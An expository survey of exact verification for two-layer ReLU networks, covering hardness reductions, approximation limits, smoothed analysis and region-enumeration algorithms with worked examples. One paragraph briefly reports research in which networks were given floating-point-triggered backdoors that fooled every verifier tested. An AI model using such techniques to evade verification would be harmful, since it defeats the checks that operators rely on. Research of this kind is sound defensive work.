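# Polynomial-time algorithms for exact verification of two-layer ReLU networks

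## Exact verification and the two-layer ReLU network

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves as required on a whole set of inputs, not only on those tested. A network is a function, and training adjusts its many numerical parameters until it fits a finite set of examples. This guarantees nothing about other inputs, and small changes to an input sometimes produce badly wrong outputs. Verification matters most where networks control machines. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) gives autonomous vehicles and collision avoidance for drones as examples.

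Much of the theory concerns networks with a single hidden layer, the shallowest kind for which exact verification is hard. The general problem for these networks is coNP-hard, so it has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. Fast exact algorithms exist for some restricted families of these networks and for some simpler questions about them.

### The network and the question

A two-layer ReLU network with d inputs, n hidden neurons and one output computes

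f(x) = c + Σ λ_i max(0, w_i·x + b_i),

where the sum runs over the neurons i = 1, …, n. Hidden neuron i forms the weighted sum w_i·x + b_i and replaces it by zero if it is negative. This replacement is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The output layer adds up the results with weights λ_i and a constant c. If the network has m outputs, the hidden layer stays the same and c and every λ_i become vectors with m entries.

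"Two-layer" counts the hidden layer and the output layer. Froese and colleagues (2024) count this way, as do Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, where an ℓ-layer network has ℓ − 1 hidden layers. Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, call the same object a shallow network. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, include the input layer in their formal definition, which would make three layers, but they state their hardness result for networks with "just one layer". A "ReLU layer" by itself is the map x ↦ max(0, Wx + b), with no output sum. Notation also varies between papers. Ferlez and Shoukry write n for the input dimension, so readers have to translate the notation before comparing running times.

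Let P be a polyhedron of inputs and Q a polyhedron of outputs, where a polyhedron is the solution set of finitely many linear inequalities. Exact verification means deciding whether f(P) ⊆ Q, i.e. whether f(x) lies in Q for every x in P. A counterexample is a point x in P with f(x) outside Q.

In the standard application, f is a classifier that has one output per class and assigns each input to the class with the largest output. P is a small box around an input x*, containing every point that differs from x* by at most ε in each coordinate. Q contains the output vectors in which the class of x* has the largest entry. With m classes, defining Q takes m − 1 inequalities, one for each other class.

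### What "exact" demands

A verifier may answer "true", "false" or "unknown". Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Either is easy to achieve alone. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound. As Szász and colleagues point out, a program that searches for counterexamples by trial and answers "true" when it finds none is complete, because a true property has no counterexamples. Exact verification requires both soundness and completeness, so any answer other than "true" means that the property fails.

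Many practical tools begin by computing only an upper bound U on the maximum of f on P. The property holds if U is below the permitted limit, but a U above the limit is inconclusive because the true maximum may still be below it. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network decisions, describes this as a "don't know" state. Complete verifiers add a search to the bounds, and according to *E-Globe* (2026) the search covers, at least in principle, every combination of active and inactive neurons.

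VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verification tools, awards 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, none for "unknown" or a timeout, and −150 for a wrong answer (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). An incomplete tool can therefore still score well, but an unsound one cannot if it gives many wrong answers.

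The meaning of "satisfiable" (SAT) differs between papers. A competition specification describes the counterexamples, so "unsatisfiable" means that the property holds. Ferlez and Shoukry instead call an instance SAT when the property holds. Sälzer and Lange study reachability, the problem of deciding whether some input in one given set has an output in another. If the second set contains the forbidden outputs, a "yes" answer means that the property fails.

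An exact verdict may not hold for the deployed network. The theorems treat f as a function on real numbers, usually with rational weights and exact arithmetic, but a deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, where the order of operations can change the result. In double precision, rounding towards −∞, evaluating 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 from left to right gives 0, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. Szász and colleagues exploited this to build networks with backdoors that only particular hardware or software triggers, and these networks misled every verifier the team tested. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not have helped, because the deployed network computes a different function from the theoretical one.

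### From several output constraints to one maximum

Suppose Q consists of the points y with v_j·y ≤ u_j for j = 1, …, k. Then f(P) ⊆ Q holds exactly when, for each j, the maximum of v_j·f(x) over P is at most u_j. (If v_j·f has no upper bound on P, the constraint fails.) The function inside the maximum is again a two-layer network, now with one output:

v_j·f(x) = v_j·c + Σ (v_j·λ_i) max(0, w_i·x + b_i).

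The hidden layer is unchanged, so verification with k output constraints is the same as k maximisations of a scalar two-layer network, and a polynomial-time algorithm for the scalar problem gives one for the full problem. For the classifier, v_j has the entry +1 at a rival class, −1 at the class of x* and 0 elsewhere, and u_j = 0. Szász and colleagues do the same by appending an affine layer that computes differences between outputs. In a two-layer network this layer merges with the output layer, so the depth does not grow.

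However, the reduction can change the signs of the output weights. Checking that −1 ≤ f(x) ≤ 1 on P requires maximising both f and −f, and if all the λ_i are positive in the first problem, they are all negative in the second. An algorithm that works only for weights of one sign may therefore be able to check only one of the two bounds.

The hardness proofs often use positivity, the problem of deciding whether a scalar-valued network f has f(x) > 0 for some x in ℝ^d. If it does, verification fails for P = ℝ^d and Q = (−∞, 0]. If c and all the biases b_i are zero, then f(tx) = t·f(x) for every t ≥ 0, so if f is positive anywhere, it is positive somewhere in every box around the origin. Restricting the inputs to such a box therefore makes positivity no easier.

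### Regions where the network is affine

A hidden neuron is active at x if w_i·x + b_i > 0. The activation pattern at x is the list of which neurons are active there. Fix a pattern and let A be its set of active neurons. Wherever this pattern occurs, the inactive neurons contribute nothing and the active ones pass their sums on unchanged, so

f(x) = c + Σ_{i in A} λ_i (w_i·x + b_i).

This is an affine function: a linear function plus a constant.

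Neuron i switches between active and inactive on the hyperplane w_i·x + b_i = 0, which is a line if d = 2 and a plane if d = 3. The n hyperplanes form a hyperplane arrangement, which divides the input space into cells, and the activation pattern is the same throughout each cell. Here, the linear regions of the network are the full-dimensional cells, but Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six non-equivalent definitions in the literature. Some depend on the neurons, while others depend only on the function f and would merge two adjacent cells with the same affine formula.

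On a single region the verification problem is a linear program (LP), the maximisation of a linear function under linear inequalities:

- maximise c + Σ_{i in A} λ_i (w_i·x + b_i),
- subject to w_i·x + b_i ≥ 0 for each active neuron i,
- w_i·x + b_i ≤ 0 for each inactive neuron i,
- and the inequalities that define P.

The variables are the d coordinates of x, and well-known algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time. The weak inequalities add the boundary to the region, which doesn't affect correctness because f is continuous. The closed regions also cover the whole input space, so a pattern that occurs only along a line or at a point doesn't need a separate LP. If the LP is infeasible, the region does not intersect P and the algorithm can skip it.

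When the maximum over P exists, it is the largest LP value over all regions. If it exceeds the limit, the point x where the LP attains it is a counterexample. The only difficulty is the number of regions, which can grow exponentially when the input dimension grows along with the number of neurons.

### A worked example

Take the network with two inputs and three hidden neurons

f(x) = max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x2 − x1) − max(0, x1 + x2)

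on the box P = [−1, 1]², and ask whether f(x) ≤ 3 there.

Neurons 1 and 2 both switch between active and inactive at the line x1 = x2, and neuron 3 switches at x1 + x2 = 0. The three neurons give only two lines, which divide the plane into four regions. The part of each region inside the box is a triangle with one corner at the origin.

| Region | Active neurons | f on the region | Maximum on the box |
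|---|---|---|---|
| x1 > x2, x1 + x2 > 0 | 1 and 3 | −2·x2 | 2, at (1, −1) |
| x1 > x2, x1 + x2 < 0 | 1 | x1 − x2 | 2, at (1, −1) |
| x1 < x2, x1 + x2 > 0 | 2 and 3 | −2·x1 | 2, at (−1, 1) |
| x1 < x2, x1 + x2 < 0 | 2 | x2 − x1 | 2, at (−1, 1) |

In the first row, for example, the triangle has corners (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). A linear function on a triangle attains its maximum at a corner, and the values of −2·x2 at these corners are 0, −2 and 2. All four programs return 2, so the exact maximum of f on the box is 2, attained at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The four programs therefore prove that f ≤ 3 on the box, and (1, −1) is a counterexample to f ≤ 1.

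Three neurons allow eight activation patterns, but neurons 1 and 2 are never active together, which rules out two. Four of the remaining six belong to the regions in the table. The other two occur only on the line x1 = x2, where either neuron 3 alone is active or no neuron is. The network therefore has six linear regions under the definition that counts every pattern that occurs, and four under the other five definitions in Stargalla and colleagues.

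Interval arithmetic, the simplest bounding method, gives a different result because it computes a range for each neuron separately and then combines the ranges. On the box, both x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 range over [−2, 2], so the first two neurons each have an output between 0 and 2. The third neuron's output is also between 0 and 2, but it is subtracted. The upper bound is therefore 2 + 2 − 0 = 4, which is valid but too loose to prove f ≤ 3. The method ignores the fact that when either of the first two neurons outputs 2, the other outputs 0.

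Splitting the box once fixes the bound in this case. On the half with x1 ≥ x2, neuron 2 is always zero and interval arithmetic gives 2 + 0 − 0 = 2; the other half is symmetric. Branch-and-bound verifiers use this idea, dividing a problem until easily computed bounds settle every part. In the worst case, they may need very many parts.

### The complexity classes

Running times depend on the encoding size N, the number of bits needed to write down the network together with P and Q. Numbers are written in binary, so a weight of one million takes 20 bits, and an algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to the weights themselves is not polynomial. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in time polynomial in N.

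NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of truth values makes every clause of a logical formula true. Each clause joins three variables or their negations by "or", and the proof of a "yes" is the list of truth values. coNP contains the problems in which every "no" has such a proof. Exact verification is in coNP because a counterexample proves a "no".

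This last step needs justification, because a counterexample is a vector of real numbers and might need far too many digits. Sälzer and Lange noticed that an earlier proof had skipped this point, and they supplied the missing argument. The activation pattern at a counterexample determines a linear program with rational coefficients. If such a program has an optimal solution, it has one whose encoding is polynomial in the size of the program, so a short counterexample exists whenever there is any.

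A problem is coNP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in coNP, and hence for every problem in NP. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, and The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still listed the question as unsolved in late November 2026. Most researchers expect that they differ. One reason is that a fast algorithm for satisfiability alone would put all of NP in P, which *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, finds more persuasive than the long record of failed attempts.

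Hardness of this kind concerns networks of every size and dimension at once. If the input dimension d is small, a finer scale is more useful:

- A problem is polynomial for fixed d if some algorithm takes time such as n^d times a polynomial in N. The power of n grows with d. The name of this class is XP.
- It is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) with respect to d if some algorithm takes time g(d) times a polynomial in N whose power does not depend on d. The function g may grow very fast.

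The difference is large in practice. With n = 1,000 and d = 10, n^d is 10^30, while 2^d·n^3 is about 10^12.

W[1]-hardness is evidence that a problem is not FPT. The model problem is to find a clique of size k, meaning k mutually connected nodes, in a graph. Trying every set of k nodes in a graph with n nodes takes time of order n^k, and researchers believe that no algorithm can remove k from the exponent. To prove that a network problem is W[1]-hard with respect to d, one translates the clique problem into it so that d depends only on k. W[2], W[3] and the classes above them presumably contain even harder problems, and all of these classes lie inside XP.

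Until recently, sharper statements usually relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which asserts that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with s variables in time 2^{o(s)}, where o(s) grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of s. The hypothesis is false. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a refutation with a computer-checked proof, and Anthropic released its own paper soon after (Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). OpenAI's algorithm runs in time 2^{O(s log log s / √log s)}, up to a polynomial factor. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler refutation a month later.

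This directly affects the literature on two-layer networks. The 2026 paper by Froese and colleagues, in a version dated September 3, derives from the ETH that algorithms with running times around n^d are essentially optimal. Because the derivation shows only that the ETH implies this lower bound, not the converse, the bound is now unproved but not refuted. The W[1]-hardness theorems do not assume the ETH and remain valid. The argument from the ETH that W[1] and FPT differ no longer works, so that separation, like P ≠ NP, is now a conjecture without support from the ETH.

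## Why the unrestricted two-layer problem is hard

To prove that verification is hard, one translates each instance of an NP-hard problem, in polynomial time, into a network and a property, so that the network has a counterexample exactly when the answer to the instance is "yes". For two-layer networks, the NP-hard problems used are 3-SAT and questions about cutting a graph in two.

### From Reluplex to a single hidden layer

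Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, the paper that introduced a verifier of that name, started from 3-SAT. Their network has one input per logical variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and a negated variable enters as 1 − x. A clause whose three literals (variables or negated variables) have the values q1, q2 and q3 becomes

1 − max(0, 1 − q1 − q2 − q3),

which is 1 if at least one literal is true and 0 if none is. The sum of these expressions counts the true clauses, and the question is whether it can equal the total number of clauses.

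The inputs are real numbers, so the reduction has to keep them from taking values between 0 and 1. For each input, Katz and colleagues added the expression max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε), with a very small ε, and required it to lie between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange noticed that every x in [0, 1] meets this requirement. If every input is 1/2, for example, the literals of each clause add up to 3/2, so every clause has the value 1 and even an unsatisfiable formula passes the test.

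Their repair uses |x − 1/2| − 1/2 instead, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. Two ReLU neurons are enough to compute it, since |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z). Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, also brought the construction down to one hidden layer and one output. For a formula with v variables and m clauses, the network is

f(x) = Σ |x_i − 1/2| − Σ max(0, 1 − q1 − q2 − q3)

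on the cube [0, 1]^v, where the first sum runs over the variables and the second over the clauses. It has 2v + m hidden neurons. The first sum is at most v/2 and reaches this value only at the corners of the cube. The second sum is never negative, and at a corner it is zero exactly when every clause is true. So f reaches v/2 if and only if the formula is satisfiable.

If the formula is unsatisfiable and each clause contains three different variables, then f ≤ v/2 − 1 on the cube. Rounding each input to the nearer of 0 and 1 moves it by some distance δ_i. Some clause is false at the rounded point, and its literals had the values δ_a, δ_b and δ_c before rounding. Hence f(x) ≤ v/2 − Σ δ_i − (1 − δ_a − δ_b − δ_c) ≤ v/2 − 1. Deciding whether f ≤ v/2 − 1/2 on the cube is therefore coNP-hard.

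### Cut weights as function values

Froese and colleagues (2024) gave a different proof, which needs no biases and no particular input set. It starts from a graph problem called Positive Cut. A cut splits the vertices of a graph into a set S and the rest, and its weight is the total weight of the edges with one end on each side. The problem is to decide whether a graph with integer edge weights, some of them negative, has a cut with weight above zero.

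Positive Cut is NP-hard because it can express an older NP-hard problem, Densest Cut. There the graph has no weights, and the question is whether some cut has edges between more than a fraction a/b of the vertex pairs it separates. To translate, give each edge the weight b − a and join every non-adjacent pair by a new edge of weight −a. If a cut separates p pairs and e of them were edges of the original graph, its new weight is

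e(b − a) − (p − e)a = eb − pa,

which is positive exactly when e/p > a/b. (Froese and colleagues multiply all the weights by b, which makes no difference.)

The network has one input x_i per vertex and two hidden neurons per edge. Both neurons have the weight w_ij of the edge as their output weight:

f(x) = Σ w_ij (max(0, x_i − x_j) + max(0, x_j − x_i)) = Σ w_ij |x_i − x_j|.

For any set S of vertices, let x_i be 1 for the vertices in S and 0 for the others. Then |x_i − x_j| is 1 if the edge between i and j crosses the cut and 0 otherwise, so f(x) is the weight of the cut. If a cut has positive weight, f therefore takes a positive value.

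The converse needs an argument, because f also takes values at points that are not made of zeros and ones. Place the vertices on a line according to their input values. Each gap between neighbouring values defines a cut, with the vertices above the gap on one side and those below it on the other. The distance |x_i − x_j| is the total length of the gaps between x_i and x_j, and these are exactly the gaps whose cuts separate i from j. Adding up over all edges gives

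f(x) = Σ (length of the gap) × (weight of its cut),

where the sum runs over the gaps. The lengths are positive, so if f(x) > 0, at least one of these cuts has positive weight.

For example, take a triangle with w_12 = 2, w_13 = −1 and w_23 = −3, and the input x = (3, 0, 1). Computing f directly gives f(x) = 2·3 − 1·2 − 3·1 = 1. The gap from 0 to 1 has length 1 and separates vertex 2 from the others, a cut of weight 2 − 3 = −1. The gap from 1 to 3 has length 2 and separates vertex 1 from the others, a cut of positive weight 2 − 1 = 1. The formula also gives 1·(−1) + 2·1 = 1.

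Positivity is therefore NP-hard for two-layer networks, even if every bias is zero. It is also in NP, because the activation pattern at a positive point is a short proof that such a point exists, so it is NP-complete.

Froese and colleagues point out that this also follows from an earlier result, Kulmburg and Althoff's 2021 proof that zonotope containment is coNP-hard. The neurons of a bias-free network f can be scaled so that every output weight is +1 or −1. Since max(0, w·x) is the maximum of y·x over points y on the line segment from 0 to w, the neurons with output weight +1 together compute the maximum of y·x over a sum of segments, which is a zonotope Z⁺. The neurons with output weight −1 likewise give a zonotope Z⁻, and f is the first maximum minus the second. So f is positive somewhere exactly when Z⁺ is not contained in Z⁻. The proof through cuts is more direct, and it shows where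 in the network the difficulty arises.

In all these constructions, the network grows with the instance. The cut network has one input per vertex of the graph, so the proof does not settle whether the problem is hard when the input dimension d is small. Froese and colleagues (2026) later proved W[1]-hardness in d. The number of neurons must also grow, because a bounded number of ReLU neurons has a bounded number of activation patterns, and Sälzer and Lange note that the problem is then solvable in polynomial time. The problem remains hard for deeper networks, because the extra layers can pass the output on unchanged.

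### Every input set that contains a ball

The hardness proof of Sälzer and Lange uses the unit cube as its input set, and some other shape might conceivably have made verification easy. Froese and colleagues excluded this for almost every set of practical interest. They fix in advance a limit t and a sequence of input sets S_1, S_2, …, with S_d in ℝ^d, so that only the network varies. They call the sequence "reasonable" if an algorithm, given a number k, can find three things in time polynomial in k:

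- a dimension d,
- a point z in ℝ^d,
- a k-dimensional affine subspace A, such that S_d contains a k-dimensional ball in A with centre z.

For every reasonable sequence and every t, deciding whether f(x) ≤ t for all x in S_d is coNP-hard.

The proof starts from a positivity instance g on ℝ^k without biases. Let T be the affine map that projects ℝ^d onto A and then identifies A with ℝ^k so that z goes to the origin. The function f(x) = g(T(x)) + t is a two-layer network with the same number of neurons as g, because T can be merged into the first layer. If f exceeds t somewhere in S_d, then g is positive at the corresponding point of ℝ^k. Conversely, if g is positive anywhere, it is positive at points arbitrarily close to the origin, because it has no biases. Whatever the radius of the ball, one of these points corresponds to a point in it, and f exceeds t there.

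Boxes, balls and half-spaces qualify, and so does every sequence of full-dimensional polyhedra with the origin in the interior. Many flat sets also qualify, such as a cube with half of its coordinates fixed. In particular, shrinking the box around an input x* does not make the worst case easier.

In practice, verification can become much faster as the box shrinks. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check an aircraft collision avoidance network with more than one hidden layer around several inputs. At one of them, Reluplex took 14,560 seconds to prove that the decision stays the same within a distance of 0.1 in each coordinate, 1,331 seconds for 0.05 and 6 seconds for 0.01. This is compatible with the hardness result because the hyperplanes of all the hidden neurons in the reduction pass through the centre z, so every neuron can switch inside the box however small it is. Around a typical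 input of a trained network, a smaller box meets fewer hyperplanes.

Finite sets and line segments are not reasonable, because they contain no balls of growing dimension. If the set is a list of points, a verifier can evaluate f at each one. Along a segment, every hidden neuron switches at most once, so f has at most n + 1 affine pieces and attains its maximum at a switching point or an endpoint. The definition also excludes sets whose dimension stays bounded, such as a plane in ℝ^d, and sets whose dimension grows only like log d. For sets of the second kind, d is exponential in k, so the algorithm could not write down z in time polynomial in k.

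The problem can still be hard on a set outside the definition. The set of corners of the cube, {0, 1}^d, is finite and so contains no ball, but deciding whether f is positive at one of them is NP-hard, because for the network Σ w_ij |x_i − x_j| this is Positive Cut.

### No constant-factor approximation of the maximum

One might settle for an estimate of the maximum. Suppose that a polynomial-time algorithm computed, for every two-layer network f, a number a(f) with

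a(f) ≤ max f ≤ C·a(f),

where the maximum is over S_d and C is some constant. If the maximum is positive, the second inequality makes a(f) positive. If a(f) is positive, the first makes the maximum positive. The sign of a(f) would therefore decide whether f exceeds zero on S_d, and Froese and colleagues conclude that no such algorithm exists for any reasonable sequence unless P = NP.

This argument holds for any C, so Froese and colleagues (2026) state the result for any multiplicative factor when the maximum is taken over a polyhedron. The result also means that no polynomial-time incomplete verifier can guarantee an upper bound within a constant factor of the true maximum for every two-layer network. But the argument depends on the difference between zero and slightly more than zero, so it has little bearing on absolute error.

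### Positive output weights and the maximum cut

The reduction from Positive Cut needs edge weights of both signs, because if all the weights are positive, any graph with an edge has a positive cut and the question is trivial. But positive output weights do not make verification easy when the limit is above zero.

Give every edge the weight 1 and restrict the inputs to the cube [0, 1]^V, with one coordinate per vertex. The maximum of

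f(x) = Σ |x_i − x_j|

is then the largest number of edges in any cut of the graph, its maximum cut. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a short proof. Hold all coordinates but one fixed. As a function of the remaining coordinate f is convex, so moving that coordinate to one of the two ends of [0, 1] does not lower f. Doing this for each coordinate in turn leads to a corner of the cube, where f counts the edges of a cut.

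For a triangle, f(x) = |x_1 − x_2| + |x_2 − x_3| + |x_1 − x_3|. The two shorter distances add up to the longest, so f is twice the difference between the largest and smallest inputs. Its maximum is 2, reached for instance at (1, 0, 0). The maximum cut is also 2, because at least two of the three vertices must be on the same side and the edge between them is not cut. Interval arithmetic bounds each of the six neurons separately by 1, which gives an upper bound of 6.

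Deciding whether a graph has a cut with at least k edges is NP-complete. Verifying that f ≤ k − 1 on the cube is therefore coNP-hard, even though f is convex, every output weight is 1 and every other weight is 0, 1 or −1. The maximum of f is still easy to estimate within a factor of 2. A random split of the vertices cuts each edge with probability 1/2, so the maximum lies between half the number of edges and the full number. The result against constant-factor approximation depends on cancellation between positive and negative terms, so it needs output weights of mixed signs.

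### Are the hard instances fragile?

These networks have very regular coefficients, and in some of them all the hyperplanes meet at one point. Training rarely produces such networks. If the hardness depended on exact coincidences, adding a little random noise to the weights would remove it.

Smoothed analysis makes the question precise. An adversary chooses an instance, random noise slightly changes its numbers, and the running time is averaged over the noise. Spielman and Teng (2004) used this idea to explain why the simplex method for linear programs is fast in practice. Soltanalian applies it to networks by adding independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every weight and bias, rounding the results to B binary places and clipping them to [−2, 2]. The input box and the limit do not change, and missing connections stay missing.

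His theorem shows that if some exact verifier had an expected running time polynomial in the network size, B and 1/σ, whatever network the adversary starts from, then NP would be contained in BPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most 1/3. The standard assumption is that NP is not contained in BPP, and this assumption is at least as strong as P ≠ NP. The theorem holds even for a fixed noise level of σ = 2^{−11}, about 0.0005, and for two-layer networks whose neurons have at most three inputs each, on a unit box.

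The construction uses four ReLU neurons per 3-SAT clause. As before, q1, q2 and q3 are the values of the literals, with inputs in [0, 1]. Three neurons compute max(0, q − 1/2), one for each literal, and have the output weight 2/3. The fourth computes max(0, (q1 + q2 + q3)/3 − 1/3) and has the output weight −1. At a corner of the box, the clause contributes the following amounts to the output g:

| True literals | First three neurons | Fourth neuron | Total |
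|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | −2/3 | 1/3 |

Points between the corners do no better. If an input is a distance δ from the nearer of 0 and 1, this costs δ/3 for every clause in which the variable occurs. A clause that is false after rounding can win back at most a third of the distances of its own three literals, so the gains never exceed the costs. With m clauses, therefore,

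max g = (m − unsat)/3,

where unsat is the smallest number of clauses that any truth assignment leaves false. In the network of Sälzer and Lange, the cost of a fractional input counts once per variable instead of once per occurrence, and the argument above guarantees a drop of only 1, however many clauses fail.

The instance tolerates the noise because the drop in the maximum grows with the formula. Håstad (2001) proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. The maximum of g is m/3 = 20m/60 in the first case and at most 18m/60 in the second. Soltanalian sets the limit at 19m/60, which leaves a margin of m/60 on either side. The output weights have a total size of 3m, so the gap also limits approximation with additive error. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always estimate the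 maximum to within less than 1/180 of that total.

The noise affects up to 14m + 4 coefficients, and its effects could add up. Soltanalian bounds the largest change in g over all inputs by a weighted sum of the changes in the coefficients, with weights that total at most 23m. The average size of a standard Gaussian variable is about 0.8, so at σ = 2^{−11} this bound averages roughly 0.009m, while the margin is about 0.017m. A sum of so many independent terms is rarely far from its average, so the correct answer stays the same with probability at least 1 − e^{−m/8}. This is above 0.9996 because the construction ensures m ≥ 64.

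The remaining step is a randomised algorithm for 3-SAT that builds the network, adds the noise, and runs the supposed verifier with a time limit of 100 times its expected running time. It fails if the noise has changed the answer, if the time runs out, or if the simulated noise differs from ideal Gaussian noise enough to affect the result. The last two each have probability at most 1/100, so the total error probability is far below 1/3.

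Soltanalian also checked the identity by computer on 18 random formulas with 18 to 47 clauses, and an independent solver found the same maxima up to errors of about 10^{−14}. He then built larger networks from blocks of 32 neurons on three inputs, which were small enough for him to compute the maximum exactly after adding noise. At σ = 0.042, more than 80 times the level in the theorem, the noise left the answer unchanged in 69.5% of cases for one block and in 99.1% for 128 blocks. At σ = 0.063 the noise shifted the maxima systematically, and adding blocks did not bring the rate to 100%. In a further experiment only one block carried the contradiction, so the margin did not grow with the network. The noise level at which his bound still guaranteed the answer in half of the cases then fell from about 0.001 for one block to below 0.00001 for 128.

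The theorem holds for a unit box, but the argument would not carry over to boxes much smaller than the noise. In such a box around a point where all the hyperplanes meet, noise in the biases would push most of the hyperplanes out of the box, so few neurons could still switch inside it.

An adversary still chooses the network to which the random noise is added, and the proof does not show how often training produces weights near a hard instance. Soltanalian makes no prediction about running times on trained networks. He also notes that polynomial-time algorithms remain possible for networks with a fixed number of inputs, few neurons that switch inside the box, or wide margins from training.

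## Few input dimensions: checking every linear region

In the hard instances above, the number of inputs d grows along with the rest of the network. If d stays fixed and only the number of neurons n grows, exact verification takes polynomial time. As in the worked example with three neurons, the algorithm finds every linear region that meets P and solves a linear program on each. We still need to prove that n neurons produce few enough regions, and that an algorithm can find them without trying all 2^n activation patterns.

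### One input

For d = 1, sorting the breakpoints is enough. A neuron with w_i ≠ 0 switches between active and inactive at the breakpoint x = −b_i/w_i. Crossing it from left to right changes the slope of f by λ_i|w_i|, because the neuron either becomes active and adds λ_i w_i to the slope (if w_i > 0) or becomes inactive and removes λ_i w_i (if w_i < 0).

A verifier therefore sorts the breakpoints, computes the value and slope of f at the left end of the interval P, and moves to the right end, updating both at each breakpoint and keeping the largest value of f. Sorting takes about n log n steps, and the rest takes a number of steps proportional to n.

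Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *SyReNN*, a paper on a tool of that name, give a small example:

f(x) = max(0, x − 1) − max(0, x) − max(0, −x) on the interval [−1, 2].

Two neurons switch at x = 0 and one at x = 1. The slope starts at 1, falls to −1 at x = 0 and rises to 0 at x = 1. The network's output at x = −1, 0, 1 and 2 is −1, 0, −1 and −1, so the maximum is 0.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) explain in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* that the same method works along a line segment in a space of any dimension. If a neuron's weighted sum is s at the start of the segment and t at the end, and s and t have opposite signs, the neuron switches on or off a fraction s/(s − t) of the way along.

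### How many regions n neurons can make

Let R(n, d) be the largest number of regions that n hyperplanes can make in ℝ^d. Start with n − 1 hyperplanes and add one more, H. It cuts some of the existing regions in two, and each region it cuts contains exactly one piece of H. The pieces are the regions that the other hyperplanes make inside H, which has dimension d − 1, so there are at most R(n − 1, d − 1) of them. Hence

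R(n, d) ≤ R(n − 1, d) + R(n − 1, d − 1).

In the plane, for example, two crossing lines make four regions. A third line crosses them in at most two points, which divide it into three pieces, so it adds at most three regions and the total is at most seven.

No hyperplanes make one region, and the recursion then gives

R(n, d) ≤ C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j hyperplanes out of n. Papers on neural networks usually cite Zaslavsky (1975) for this bound. Hyperplanes in general position reach it, and parallel or coinciding hyperplanes make fewer regions. If n ≤ d, the sum is 2^n and every activation pattern can occur. If d is fixed and n grows, the sum grows like n^d/d!, as Ferlez and Shoukry note.

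With n = 100 neurons, there are 2^100 (about 1.3 × 10^30) activation patterns. The bound is much smaller but rises quickly with d. The last column assumes that a verifier takes one millisecond per region.

| Inputs d | Regions at most | Time at 1 ms per region |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 0.1 seconds |
| 2 | 5,051 | 5 seconds |
| 3 | 166,751 | 3 minutes |
| 5 | 79,375,496 | 22 hours |
| 10 | about 1.9 × 10^13 | about 600 years |

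Doubling the number of neurons multiplies the bound by about 4 for two inputs and by roughly 1,000 for ten.

### Listing the regions

A bound on the number of regions doesn't yet give an algorithm, because a verifier still has to find out which of the 2^n patterns occur. For a single pattern this is easy. Write σ_i = 1 if neuron i is active in the pattern and σ_i = −1 if it is not, and solve the linear program

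- maximise t,
- subject to σ_i (w_i·x + b_i) ≥ t for every neuron i,
- and 0 ≤ t ≤ 1.

Froese and colleagues (2026) use this program in one of their proofs. The pattern belongs to a full-dimensional region exactly when the program's optimum is above zero. But testing every pattern would require solving 2^n programs.

The simplest remedy is to add the neurons one at a time. The verifier keeps a list of regions that at first contains only P, which we assume for now is full-dimensional. For each neuron i, it solves two linear programs per region to find the maximum and minimum of w_i·x + b_i. If the maximum is positive and the minimum is negative, the neuron's hyperplane cuts the region, and the two parts replace it on the list. Otherwise the region stays whole, and the verifier only records whether the neuron is active there.

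At every step, each pattern on the list occurs in P. The list never shrinks, so it is longest at the end, when it has at most R(n, d) entries. The method therefore needs at most 2n·R(n, d) linear programs. For 100 neurons and two inputs, this bound can be tightened to 333,500 because the list is short during the early steps.

This method has to store the whole list. Ferlez and Shoukry instead use reverse search, an algorithm published by Avis and Fukuda in 1996, which moves from region to region. Two regions that share a facet have activation patterns that differ in one neuron, so solving one linear program per neuron finds all of a region's neighbours. If several neurons share a hyperplane, they switch together, and the verifier has to treat them as one. Moving between neighbours can reach every region, because a line segment between any two regions can be chosen to cross the hyperplanes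 one at a time.

An ordinary search through the neighbours would have to store a list of the regions it has already visited. Reverse search instead uses a fixed rule that assigns every region except the starting one a single neighbour as its parent. These links form a tree. The algorithm walks through the tree and recomputes parents as needed, so it visits each region once without storing a list. In total it solves on the order of d·n^(d+1)/d! linear programs.

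For fixed d, an older algorithm by Edelsbrunner, O'Rourke and Seidel lists all the regions in O(n^d) time. This growth rate is the best possible because the number of regions can also grow as n^d. Ferlez and Shoukry mention the algorithm as an optimal but impractical alternative.

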